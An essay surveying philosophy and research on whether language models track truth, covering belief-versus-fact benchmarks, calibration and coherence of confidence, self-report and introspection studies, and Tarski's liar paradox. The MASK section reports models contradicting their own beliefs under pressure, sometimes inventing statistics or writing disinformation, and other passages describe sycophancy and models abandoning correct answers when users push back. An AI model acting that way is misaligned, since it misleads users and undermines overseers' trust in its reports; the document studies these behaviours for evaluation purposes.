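An interpreter needs to know which sentences the speaker accepts. A person's sincere agreement is a workable sign of acceptance, but a model's assertions, verdicts and internal signals often conflict. An interpreter who starts from the model's assertions may therefore assign different meanings to its words than one who starts from its verdicts.

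*Language Without Propositions* concludes that the principle of charity fails for current models because their falsehoods are too pervasive. This is hard to accept given the best models' high accuracy on AA-Omniscience and the very broad agreement between strong models and people on everyday matters. The paper argues more convincingly that people who make mistakes usually do so within a system of beliefs they can use to justify what they say, whereas a model generates true and false sentences by the same statistical process.

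Agreement is also weaker evidence when it comes from a model than when it comes from a person. A stranger who agrees with us that it is raining has presumably noticed the rain, but the outputs of a model trained on our sentences would largely match what we say even if it had learned only which sentences we tend to write.

### Can the same text fit different facts?

Bouyamourn (2023), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure*, formalizes a version of this worry. Each sentence ℓ describes one state of the world, R(ℓ). A valuation V assigns a state 1 if it obtains and 0 if it does not, and V₀ is the valuation for the actual world. So ℓ is true if and only if V₀(R(ℓ)) = 1. A model learns from a body of text C, receives a prompt P, and outputs ŷ, the most probable string given C and P.

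Bouyamourn's first theorem is that ŷ can be the most probable output without being true. The proof has three steps:

1. Take two valuations, V₁ and V₂, such that ŷ is true on V₁ and false on V₂.
2. The model computes its output from C and P alone. No valuation enters the computation, so the output is ŷ in either case.
3. Nothing in the computation rules out that V₂ is the actual valuation. If it is, the most probable output is false.

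A second theorem extends this to a model that learned only from true sentences. If ŷ goes beyond what C contains, we can choose V₁ and V₂ so that both make every sentence in C true but differ on ŷ. For example, a model trained on "Riga is in Latvia" and "Tallinn is in Estonia" could output "Tartu is in Latvia", which is false, though neither training sentence rules it out.

The theorems depend on these conditions:

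- Each sentence has exactly one meaning, and each state either obtains or does not. Bouyamourn acknowledges that many sentences of natural language are ambiguous or have no truth value.
- The model receives strings without their truth values. This fits pre-training. It fits post-training less well, because a reward for an answer that developers have verified carries information about V₀.
- Sentences are units without inner structure. Bouyamourn leaves words like "not" and "and" to later work. With them, some new sentences would be safe: if A and B are both in a true C, "A and B" cannot be false.

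The theorems show that models aren't guaranteed to produce truths, and Bouyamourn says explicitly that this doesn't mean they always produce falsehoods. How often they do depends on the link between what people write and the facts, which the proof sets aside. Step 3 changes the world while keeping the text the same, but if Riga had been in Estonia, people would have written different sentences about it. The same proof would apply to a historian who has only read books about Riga, since the books do not logically guarantee anything that goes beyond them.

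Bouyamourn's remedy is to let the model generate freely, then replace every output that does not paraphrase a sentence in a verified set with "I don't know". The remaining outputs are true if the verified sentences are true and the paraphrases are correct. In the version that uses sensors instead of text, the proof assumes an "oracle" that never misperceives anything. Someone still has to find out the facts, so the remedy assumes access to them.

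The theorems provide no evidence about shared meaning, because Bouyamourn uses the same R for the model and for everyone else. "Tartu is in Latvia" counts as false because, under that R, it describes Tartu as being in Latvia. If we could choose a different R for the model, we could find one that made the sentence true.

### Propositions, indifference and prediction

*Language Without Propositions* looks for the fault inside the model and distinguishes two problems. The truth source problem is that a model's inputs do not reliably mark true statements as true, and the truth representation problem is that nothing inside the model is suited to being true or false. The paper defines a proposition as a unit that has a truth value or a probability, that can be found and changed separately, and that training or a knowledge base ties to a state of affairs.

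Its most concrete evidence comes from attempts to edit facts in a model. When researchers corrected one model's answer for the capital of Namibia from "Namibia" to "Windhoek", the model became less likely to give "Moscow" as the capital of Russia. This would be surprising if the model stored each fact separately.

The paper then argues that a model can avoid falsehoods only if it represents truth, and that it can represent truth only if it represents propositions. The first step is doubtful, because a pocket calculator displays correct sums without representing truth. The paper grants that current models do represent simple propositions, each spread over a vast number of vectors. So on this account, models lack separate storage for each proposition, and it's far from clear that human brains have that. The paper proposes giving each basic proposition its own vector, but acknowledges that this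 remedy is speculative.

Tarski's definition requires only sentences, so an evaluator can mark "Riga is in Latvia" true whether or not the model represents that proposition as a separate unit. The argument that models lack propositions matters more for whether a model means anything by "true" and for whether it is honest, since judging honesty requires comparing the sentence with a belief.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, argue that systems like ChatGPT produce outputs without regard for truth. They take the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguishes a liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, from a bullshitter, who doesn't care about it. *Language Without Propositions* draws the same comparison but holds that a model has no concept of truth to disregard, whereas a human bullshitter understands what truth is and could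 decide to respect it.

These arguments lean on the fact that training rewards prediction. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, answered earlier arguments of this kind, including the well-known description of a language model as a "stochastic parrot". They compare the model to an investor who cares only about profit. In standard decision theory, she picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

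sum over all possible states *s* of P(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*)

An investor's utility function U measures how much she wants each outcome, and her probability function P contains her beliefs about which state is actual. Even if she wants only profit, she still has beliefs about companies, because she cannot calculate expected utility without P. Similarly, a model whose training rewards only prediction may track the truth because this helps it predict. Suppose a travel diary contains the words "We drove north from Riga and crossed the border into". A model with an accurate map of the region can predict "Estonia" even if the sentence appears nowhere else.

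Levinstein and Herrmann treat whether models have beliefs as a largely empirical question, and do not conclude that they do. They point out that some environments put little pressure on anyone to be accurate. Their reply therefore refutes the claim that a predictor *cannot* track truth, but leaves open whether any particular model does.

When a model predicts text from a flat-Earth forum, the best prediction is often false, so a good predictor has to track who is writing as well as what is true. People also write "that's true" after statements they accept, whether or not those statements are true. Pre-training therefore rewards a model for predicting what a given writer accepts. This is a reason to suspect that the model doesn't mean by "true" what its evaluators mean, but it isn't proof, since children also learn the word from people who are sometimes wrong.

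### Having a meaning and correcting a mistake

Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, separates whether a system's words have content from whether anything can correct the system when it is wrong. Philosophers disagree about content. Bender and Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded people and learns to imitate one of them. They argued that its messages have no connection to the things the people discuss. Mandelkern and Linzen imagined Izzy, who has lived in a sensory-deprivation chamber since birth and knows the world only through a text screen, and argued that his words still refer to things. On their view, a word's history can secure its reference, so a model's "Riga" could refer to Riga because the model got the word from people who used it for Riga. This would partly supply the account of reference that Field found missing in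 Tarski.

Reynolds takes no position on reference because, either way, neither the octopus nor Izzy can correct a mistake that never shows up on the cable or the screen.

Reynolds calls an output *answerable* to the facts to the extent that a mismatch with them can affect what the system produces, accepts or withdraws. Some answerability is inherited, because people corrected maps and encyclopedias before models learned from them, and the effects of those corrections can survive training. Answerability is live if a new mismatch can still affect the output. Reynolds's example is the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". Its truth condition is the same whatever produces it, but it is strongly answerable when it comes from a calibrated instrument and weakly answerable when a model writes it because such reports usually contain a number like that.

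Correcting new mistakes requires five things, which the table illustrates with a small programming task. A model has written a function that counts the days between two dates and has claimed that it works, but the function gives wrong results in leap years.

| What correction requires | Model alone | Model that runs the code and reads the error |
|---|---|---|
| The relevant fact reaches the system | No: it has the text of the function but no result | Yes: the function runs on real dates |
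| The system can detect a mismatch | Only if it spots the bug by rereading | Yes: a test expects 366 and gets 365 |
| The check does not repeat the original mistake | Doubtful: the same model is checking itself | Mostly: the computer runs the code as written, but the model may have written a bad test |
| The mismatch is specific enough to act on | Only if rereading finds the faulty line | Usually: the message identifies the failed test |
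| The system can improve its output in time | Yes, but it has nothing new to act on | Yes: it can fix the function before answering |

"This function works" has the same truth condition in both columns, so running the code does not change what the sentence means. But it makes the model's use of "works" depend on whether functions actually work. Like the speaker who says "Līst" on wet days, the model now produces different outputs when the facts differ, so an interpreter can match its words against those facts.

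Tests can correct the model only on what they cover. If no test includes a leap year, the model will go on asserting that the function works, and it can't learn the population of Riga by running code unless the code fetches a record. Training against an automatic checker has a similar limit, because the checker can correct the model's outputs only during training unless the developers add it to the deployed system.

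Feedback can also push a model towards the wrong target. Reynolds describes a sycophantic model, one that tells users what they want to hear, as accurately tracking its raters' approval. If raters approve of confident agreement, their feedback could pull the model's use of "true" towards "the user will accept this", and more of the same feedback would make the problem worse. This diagnosis is more useful than indifference to truth, because it implies that the model needs a way to track the truth rather than a better attitude towards it.

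Reynolds's predictions still need testing on real systems. One prediction is that a search tool should mainly help with medical questions that guidelines can answer, and a measuring tool with questions about a particular patient's current state. Reynolds accepts that if search alone improved answers to both kinds of question equally, this would count against the distinction between routes.

### Keeping "true", "known" and "believed" apart

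We can test a model's use of "true" without first settling what its words refer to. Anyone who uses "true" in the ordinary way accepts both "p" and "p is true" or neither. "Known" and "believed" don't follow this pattern. If Mary knows that p, then p is true, but p can be true without her knowing it, and she can believe that p whether it is true or false.

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, examined how well models handle these differences. Their benchmark, KaBLE, applies 13 question templates to 1,000 statements, half of them true and half false, which makes 13,000 questions. The possible answers are "yes", "no" and "undeterminable". The templates include:

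- "Is it true that p?"
- "I know that p. Is it true that p?"
- "I believe that p. Is it true that p?"
- "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?"
- "Mary believes that p. Does Mary believe that p?"

For the last two, the right answer is always "yes", even if p is false. A journal article covering 24 models followed the preprint in 2025. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) gives its main results. "Newer" models here are GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and later models.

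| | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in verifying true statements | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy in verifying false statements | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| How much less likely to acknowledge "I believe that p" when p is false | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Reduction in accuracy for other people's beliefs | 15.5% | 1.6% |

In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), James Zou, one of the study's leaders, gives the example of telling ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains and then asking what fraction he believes they use. ChatGPT explains that the 10% figure is a myth and does not acknowledge that he believes it.

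The difficulty seems to lie in talking to a user who is wrong, rather than in telling "believed" from "true". If models confused the two, Mary's false beliefs should cause as much trouble as the user's, but in newer models they cause almost none.

The results for "know" are harder to interpret. Suzgun and colleagues report 92.1% accuracy on verification with a cue such as "I know" and 85.7% without one, which they take as a sign that models rely on surface wording. But a user's claim to know something is weak evidence for it, so some shift towards "yes" is reasonable. The template is also a poor test of whether a model understands that knowledge implies truth. When p is false, "I know that p" contradicts the facts, and the benchmark has no set answer. When p is true, a model that ignores "I know" and only checks p is marked correct.

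### A rerun in 2026

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, repeated the first-person belief test on ten open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run), including four from the Qwen 3.5 family. They also replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions. With "believe", the models were on average 28 percentage points less accurate when the statement was false than when it was true. The gap was 50 points with "I vaguely remember that p" and 49 with "I am certain that p". With "I seriously doubt that p", the models were 14 points more accurate when the statement was false.

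The models' written reasoning suggests why. In one case, a user supposed that Pope Urban III had called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Asked whether the user supposed this, Google's Gemma 3 12B pointed out that the pope was Urban II and the rule was Muslim, and answered "no". In 42.9% of 9,000 pieces of reasoning, the models mainly checked the facts in this way. When the statement was false, they answered correctly 25.1% of the time after such reasoning, compared with 75.8% of the time otherwise.

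Nguyen and Salim then added an instruction saying that the task was "not fact checking" but answering the question about the user's belief. Average accuracy on false statements rose from 48.3% to 80.7% for four expressions including "believe" and "think". An instruction to check facts lowered it to 37.2%. They call the problem task confusion, in which the model answers whether a statement is true when asked whether the user believes it.

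This is a plausible explanation, but the right answer in the belief test is always "yes", so a model that answered "yes" to everything would score 100%. Nguyen and Salim moved "yes" to different positions among the options, which rules out a preference for the first option but not a preference for the word "yes". The new instruction may have worked partly by making the models more likely to say "yes".

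Their data allow a better check, because they also asked the same models, "I believe that p. Is it true that p?" A model can do well on both questions only if it treats them differently. The table averages accuracy over true and false statements and includes two hypothetical models for comparison.

| Model | "Do I believe that p?" | "Is it true that p?" |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary: always answers "yes" | 50% of statements are false, but still 100% | 50% |
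| Imaginary: always checks p, without error | 50% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.4% | 90.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 88.1% | 87.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 64.7% | 89.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.1% | 60.9% |

Llama 3.3 70B clearly treats the belief question and the truth question differently. Even if all its mistakes were on false statements, it would have answered "yes" to the belief question and "no" to the truth question for about three quarters of the false statements. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B answers much more like the imaginary fact-checker, although it is a newer model. The rerun did not include the strongest closed models of 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, so it may provide little evidence about them.

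*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* studied 41 open-weight models and found a more human-like pattern. Both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief to John after reading "John thinks" than after an indirect cue such as "John looks in the". The word "thinks" allows for error, unlike "knows", and the models' responses reflected this. However, only 34% of the models were sensitive to what a character would know from the story, so responding to the verb is apparently easier than tracking what each character has seen.

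These tests separate "true" from "believed by the user" or "believed by Mary". They are less useful for separating it from "widely accepted", because hardly anyone accepts that Buddhists ruled the Holy Land. The brain myth works better. A model that uses the words as we do should answer "no" when asked whether the myth is true and "yes" when asked whether many people believe it. Separating "true" from "what the best sources state" is harder still, because it requires statements that the best sources get wrong. An evaluator who relies on the same sources can usually identify such statements only after someone has corrected them.

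## Asking a model whether its own answer is true

An evaluator who cannot look up the right answer can ask the model how likely its own answer is to be true. Even rough self-reports would help users choose which answers to check. Scoring rules that penalise wrong answers also help a model only if it can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Researchers have also looked in self-reports for signs that a model has some grasp of truth, or at least has beliefs to compare with its assertions.

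### Three ways to obtain a self-report

Suppose a model has answered "Latvia" when asked which country Riga is in. Researchers mostly measure its confidence in one of three ways:

- They show the model the question and its answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and record the probability the model gives to the word "True". They write this as P(True).
- They ask the model to state a percentage or a probability.
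- They ask the original question many times and count. If 12 of 16 answers are "Latvia", the confidence is 0.75.

The counting method does not refer to truth. It assumes that the variation in a model's answers matches the model's uncertainty, and it needs a judge to recognize that "Latvia" and "the Republic of Latvia" are the same answer.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested P(True) on Anthropic models of up to 52 billion weights. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) mostly stayed near 0.5 and was a poor guide to how often the answers were right. With twenty examples it became a reasonably good guide, and answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right far more often than the model's answers overall. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them helped further, at least for short answers. These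 results are for base models. A post-trained model's probabilities looked badly off, but flattening them all by one fixed amount largely corrected this.

Kadavath and colleagues describe P(True) as a question about "accepted truth in the wider world", so it does not separate truth from accepted opinion. They also point out that a language model usually has no explicit way to distinguish text it wrote from text someone else supplied. P(True) is therefore the same kind of verdict the model would give on anyone else's answer.

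### Calibration and the Brier score

A model is calibrated if, for every confidence level *p*, a share *p* of the answers it gives with that confidence are right. The Brier score measures the distance between confidence and outcome for each answer and averages the squares:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering "50%" every time scores 0.25. (Both measures assume that the report does not change whether the answer is right, which holds for questions about cities but not for every sentence.)

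Now take a model that reports 70% after every answer and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21.

One model is right 70 times in 100, but its reported confidence can't be used to distinguish its true answers from its false ones. A second model is also right 70 times in 100, but it reports 90% confidence for 60 of its answers and 40% for the other 40.

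| | Always reports 70% | Reports 90% or 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70 of 100 | 54 of 60 at 90%, 16 of 40 at 40% |
| Perfectly calibrated | yes | yes |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Chance that a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one (ties count half) | 0.50 | 0.79 |

The second model is more useful, and the Brier score reflects this, but neither model needs a concept of truth. A one-line program that prints "70%" could produce the first model's reports. The second model might report 90% for every question about a capital and 40% for every question about a birthday, regardless of its answer.

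Calibration also depends on the set of questions. If the first model is right about 90% of geography questions and 50% of history questions, and the test has equal numbers of each, it is perfectly calibrated on the whole test but off by 20 points on each subject.

### Calibrated and incoherent

If there are only two truth values, the definition's clause for "not" makes exactly one of "Riga is in Latvia" and "Riga is not in Latvia" true, so their probabilities of being true must add up to 1. A model that gives 0.7 to a statement and 0.5 to its negation breaks this rule. Someone who bet at those probabilities would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the statement is true and 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is false, and would lose 20 cents either way because only one ticket pays out.

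A calibration test that asks each question in only one form cannot detect this. Even a test that includes both forms can miss it, as an invented set of 200 statements and their 200 negations shows:

| | Confidence in each statement | Statements that are true | Confidence in each negation | Negations that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 statements | 0.7 | 70 | 0.5 | 30 |
| 100 other statements | 0.5 | 70 | 0.3 | 30 |

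The model gives 0.7 to 100 sentences, of which 70 are true, and 0.3 to another 100, of which 30 are true. It gives 0.5 to the negations of these 200 sentences, and 30 + 70 = 100 of those negations are true. The model is perfectly calibrated over all 400 sentences, yet its numbers for a statement and its negation always add up to 1.2 or 0.8. They are therefore not probabilities of truth in Tarski's sense, which would add up to 1 because exactly one of the two sentences is true.

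Real systems break the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must sum to 1. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) took 160 short texts, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applies. For each label X, they asked whether it was true that the label was X, and separately whether it was true that the label was not X, which made 480 pairs of questions. For Jev, a commercial model that outputs probabilities instead of text, the sum differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, about five times what random variation between repeated calls would produce. For the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, the average difference was 0.122 using probabilities written in its output and 0.293 using probabilities read from its first output word. With the first-word method, Qwen's answer was "no" to both the statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs.

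Rejecting both a statement and its negation is a mistake if "true" means true, but it would be correct if "true" meant "widely accepted", since people may accept neither. A quirk in how Qwen's answers were read is a simpler explanation for them than this second meaning, because the same weights erred in the opposite direction when the model stated its probabilities. Not all language models have this fault. Li and colleagues had turned off Qwen's step-by-step reasoning, and they cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to almost exactly 1.

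Coherence isn't enough for truth either. A model that gave 0.9 to every falsehood and 0.1 to its negation would pass this test.

### CoherenceBench

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, argue that confidence should meet three conditions, and test them with a benchmark that Matta and colleagues named CoherenceBench when they presented it at a workshop of ICML, a machine learning conference:

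- *Structural coherence*: confidences obey the laws of probability. Those for rival answers to one question add up to 1, for example.
- *Faithfulness*: confidence stays the same when someone rewords the question or the answer.
- *Usefulness*: confidence is calibrated, and right answers get more of it than wrong ones.

The experiments did not test negation. The main ones compared the three kinds of self-report on one Qwen model with 30 billion weights, with 16 attempts at each question.

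| | Stated probability | P(True) | Agreement among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average miss from a sum of 1 | 5.055 | 4.132 | 0 (by construction) |
| Average miss from the product rule | 0.060 | 0.268 | 0.257 |
| Calibration error | 0.778 | 0.700 | 0.251 |
| Chance that a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one | 0.559 | 0.596 | 0.825 |

A miss of 5 is possible because the model gave nearly every answer a confidence close to 1. If 16 attempts produce six different answers and each gets a confidence of about 1, the sum is about 6. These high confidences also explain the good result for stated probabilities in the second row. The product rule requires confidence in a two-step answer to equal confidence in the first step times confidence in the second given the first, which holds automatically when all three are 1. On these hard factual questions, asking the model directly therefore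 gave much worse information than counting its answers.

Matta and colleagues emphasise that confidence was lower on the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time. This figure comes from the counting method on the Qwen model. In smaller runs on five other models, it ranged from 14% to 40%.

The rule behind the 31% may count some confident mistakes about a question's first step as incoherence. For the question "In which country is this composer's birthplace?", the easier version supplies the right birthplace and asks only for the country. Matta and colleagues reason that anyone who gets the full question right must also get the easier one right, so confidence in the easier one cannot be lower. But a model might be nearly certain, wrongly, that the birthplace is Riga, and answer "Latvia" with 95% confidence. If the evaluator then supplies the real birthplace, a village that hardly appears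 in the model's training text, the model might give its best guess only 50%. The two figures concern different places, so they can both hold without breaking the laws of probability. The product rule has the same weakness.

Matta and colleagues acknowledge that the violations could also arise because the counting method measures how a model's answers vary, which may not equal its confidence. They argue, fairly, that either fault makes the numbers unfit for decisions that treat them as probabilities. They also report that common interventions improve calibration without restoring coherence, but their results are more mixed. Telling a small Llama model to think step by step cut its calibration error by 22% and its deviation from the product rule by 41%, but rewording the question still changed its confidence about as much as before.

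### Comparing beliefs with statements under pressure

An evaluator measures honesty by comparing a model's assertions with its beliefs rather than with the facts. The MASK benchmark of Ren and colleagues does this with 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each example contains a proposition (such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%), the correct answer, a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it, and neutral questions about the same fact.

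The evaluator first runs the pressure prompt, which may ask for a press statement or a grant proposal. In separate conversations, the evaluator then asks the neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no propositions, adds two indirect questions about related details. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A program then checks whether the judge model's interpretation of the pressured statement matches that belief.

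*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure on the model: to misstate a well-known fact, to misstate a fact given privately in its instructions, to stand by a falsehood it has already produced, to invent statistics, to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, and to write disinformation on request.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. The share of examples in which a model contradicted its own belief ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. Models trained with more computing power tended to get more facts right but also to contradict their own beliefs more often. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty.

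Some later models do much better. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b an honesty score of 88.3%, against about 45% for the report's own model. It defines the score as the share of honest responses. If this means that evasive answers earn nothing, the comparable best result in 2025 was 46%. *Lies We Can See* (2026) reran the public test on 12 models that process images as well as text, and found high honesty for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports worse results. In a study it summarises, which used the MASK design, about 83% yielded to pressure, and neither size nor stronger reasoning guaranteed honesty.

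Researchers can also raise the score by changing the model's activations while it answers. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), adding a fixed pattern to the activations raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 53.6% to 81.2%. The gains were largest for known and privately given facts and smaller for statistics.

### What makes the neutral answer a belief?

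MASK works only if the neutral answer is what the model believes. Ren and colleagues support this assumption with two findings. Larger models pass the consistency checks more often, as one would expect if they had stable beliefs. And when a follow-up message removed the pressure and gave GPT-4o a chance to disown its earlier statement, its response agreed with MASK's classification in 83.6% of the clearly honest or dishonest cases.

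The second check is weaker than it sounds because the follow-up is another question to the same model under neutral conditions, like the questions that defined the belief. If the model answered those questions with what its raters preferred to hear, it would probably answer the follow-up the same way, and the answers would still agree. The check does rule out some errors, such as a judge misreading the pressured statement.

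Philosophers have asked for more than repeated agreement. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, distinguish plain belief, which is high confidence in a proposition, from a stricter kind called belief+. A system believes+ a proposition if it also believes everything that follows from it and nothing that contradicts it. The two indirect questions in MASK are a small sample of such a test. No person could pass the full test, since anyone who believed+ the axioms of mathematics would have believed the Riemann hypothesis long before its proof in November 2026.

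Models also do badly against exact standards. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' beliefs from their activations and checked them against four inequalities that coherent probabilities must satisfy. No model met all four in more than 0.206% of cases. The tolerance was only a hundred-millionth, so this result mainly shows that an evaluator needs to measure how far a model is from coherence. Fierro and colleagues also describe a more practical standard, which requires a belief to support correct predictions about relevant matters. Under this standard, a model that believes Riga is in Latvia should plan a route from Riga to Vilnius that is consistent with that belief.

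Even when a model contradicts a genuine belief, it is lying only if it intends someone to accept the statement as true. Ren and colleagues design the situations to involve this intention but do not check for it in each answer. They exclude obvious fiction, but a model that continues a misleading draft may be treating the task as a writing exercise, in which case its text is performative and not a lie. The score is best read as the rate at which a model's statements differ from its neutral answers in situations where the difference could mislead someone.

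### Four readings of one conversation

If a model had a single belief about an answer, different ways of measuring its confidence should roughly agree. *Not One Belief* (Tran, October 2026) tested this over a conversation. A model answered a trivia question, the user sent one of several fixed replies, and the model answered again. Before and after the reply, Tran recorded the model's stated confidence, the probability it gave to the words of its answer, the output of a probe, and P(True). He trained the probe to separate right from wrong first answers and then left it unchanged.

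The table gives results for 200 questions put to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. About 60% of its first answers were correct. The four columns on the right show the average change in each reading.

| User's reply | Right afterwards | Stated confidence | Probability of the words | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 57% | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.007 |
| Agrees | 56.5% | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.002 |
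| Objects and names a wrong answer | 44.5% | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.258 |
| Objects and names the right answer | 84.5% | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | −0.003 |

In the last row, accuracy rose by about 25 points, while stated confidence fell and P(True) did not change. Evaluators who each tracked only one of these measures would have reached different conclusions.

The model's final answer depended mainly on whether the user suggested an answer. Objecting and naming the right answer corrected 65 errors, and naming it without objecting corrected 57. Naming a wrong answer without objecting overturned 77 right answers. Saying only "I think that's wrong" corrected 12 errors and overturned 71 right answers.

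These results bear on whether consistency is a sign of belief. Of the first answers, 81 were wrong and stayed wrong when the user asked again. Starting a new chat corrected none of them, so they would pass a test of repetition, but naming the right answer corrected between 75% and 95% of them, depending on the phrasing. It is an odd sort of belief that stays the same when the question is repeated but usually changes when someone suggests another answer, although a person who had guessed might behave in the same way.

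The probe's score rose by 0.38 on answers that stayed wrong and by 0.64 on answers that changed from wrong to right. It tracked the answer the model kept or adopted, whether or not that answer was true, though researchers might have taken it for a truth signal. When Tran tested the probe on questions left out of its training, this pattern held for Qwen2.5-7B, had some support in Llama 3 8B, and failed for four other models. It is a general question about activations what such probes detect and how far they reflect a model's judgement of its own answers.

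Tran argues correctly that readings which respond to different things cannot all estimate one underlying confidence, but one of them still might. P(True) is the best candidate in this experiment. After the user objected and named a wrong answer, it ranked right answers above wrong ones as well as before (0.86, against 0.85), while the score for the probability of the words fell from 0.85 to 0.63 and the probe's score fell from 0.85 to 0.65. Stated confidence had the lowest score at the start of the conversation, at 0.56. It may instead track whether a model will later commit to its answer. In a single-turn study by Kumaran, which Tran summarises, stated confidence predicted this better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

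The evidence is limited mostly to models with between 3 and 14 billion weights. The exact pattern in the table is specific to one model, but the disagreement between the readings replicated across models. The comparison of the four readings was also exploratory. Tran had set out to test two other hypotheses; one failed and the other was inconclusive.

### Does a model know something an outsider does not?

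A model has privileged access if its self-reports draw on internal states that outside observers cannot reach. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates this with hunger, which you can feel without watching yourself but other people must infer from your face or words. An accurate self-report does not by itself prove privileged access. For example, a model that has just written a sentence can identify its own sampling temperature, which controls how random its word choice is. But its report follows the style of the sentence rather than the actual setting, so any careful reader could make the same report.

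The obvious way to test a model's self-reports about truth is to compare them with another model's predictions. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. When the models could also see the answers, Qwen did better than Llama even on Llama's own answers, presumably because it knew more of the facts.

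In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) suspected that such comparisons hide a model's advantage in judging its own answers, because models tend to fail on the same questions. In their data, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so one model could predict another's success well by predicting its own. They trained probes on the activations of three models, then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a probe on the model's own activations now beat the best probe on another model's by about 5%, but in mathematics it still had no advantage. This would make sense if a model's own activations reveal whether it has retrieved a stored fact, while other models can judge the difficulty of a calculation equally well. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had found a hint of this advantage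 when two similar models trained on different text each predicted its own success slightly better than the other's.

Tests of other kinds of self-knowledge have produced conflicting results. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted their own behaviour from a record of their past behaviour, but less accurately than an outside model given the same record (the correlations with actual behaviour were 0.19 and 0.28). *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its choices helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations by different models did, even stronger ones. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), models trained only on decisions learned to report their own preferences faithfully, and their reports and decisions seemed to share a mechanism, but only in one simple setting. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey,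 calls the evidence mixed.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that privileged access is not enough for introspection in a strong sense. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold. Its report would depend on its internal state, but nothing in the program would represent that state as its own. They therefore also require the model to represent its other representations.

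Singh and colleagues rechecked an experiment in which Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, added the pattern for a concept to Claude's activations, and Claude sometimes reported that something was unusual. They could not use Claude's activations, so they tested four open-weight models and added trials in which an ordinary prompt pushed the model towards the concept. The models often reported these, too, as tampering with their activations. They seemed to detect that something was odd but not where it came from. In another experiment, models had to predict labels derived from their own activations, and simple classifiers that saw only the input did just as well.

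A confidence score can help an evaluator decide which answers to trust, wherever the score comes from. Xiao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight model on the past successes and failures of eight models, and it predicted whether answers were right more accurately than Llama 3 70B's own confidence did. But the source matters a great deal when evaluating honesty. If a model's report of 90% reflects only how easy the question looks, it gives no evidence about what the model believes, so an evaluator cannot use it to decide whether the model's next assertion is a lie.

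## Self-reference and why a language cannot define its own truth

When a model outputs "My last answer was true", it uses the word "true" in the same language as the answer it describes. This breaks an assumption of Tarski's definition, which is that "true" belongs to a separate language from the sentences it describes. The definition needs this assumption to avoid the liar paradox, an ancient Greek puzzle about a sentence that denies its own truth.

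### The liar in three steps

Tarski used a sentence, here called *s*, that identifies itself by its place on the page. Slightly shortened, *s* reads "The sentence on page 347, line 31, is not true", and it appears on page 347, line 31.

1. *s* is true if and only if the sentence on page 347, line 31, is not true. (This is the T-sentence for *s*.)
2. *s* is the sentence on page 347, line 31. (Anyone can check this by looking.)
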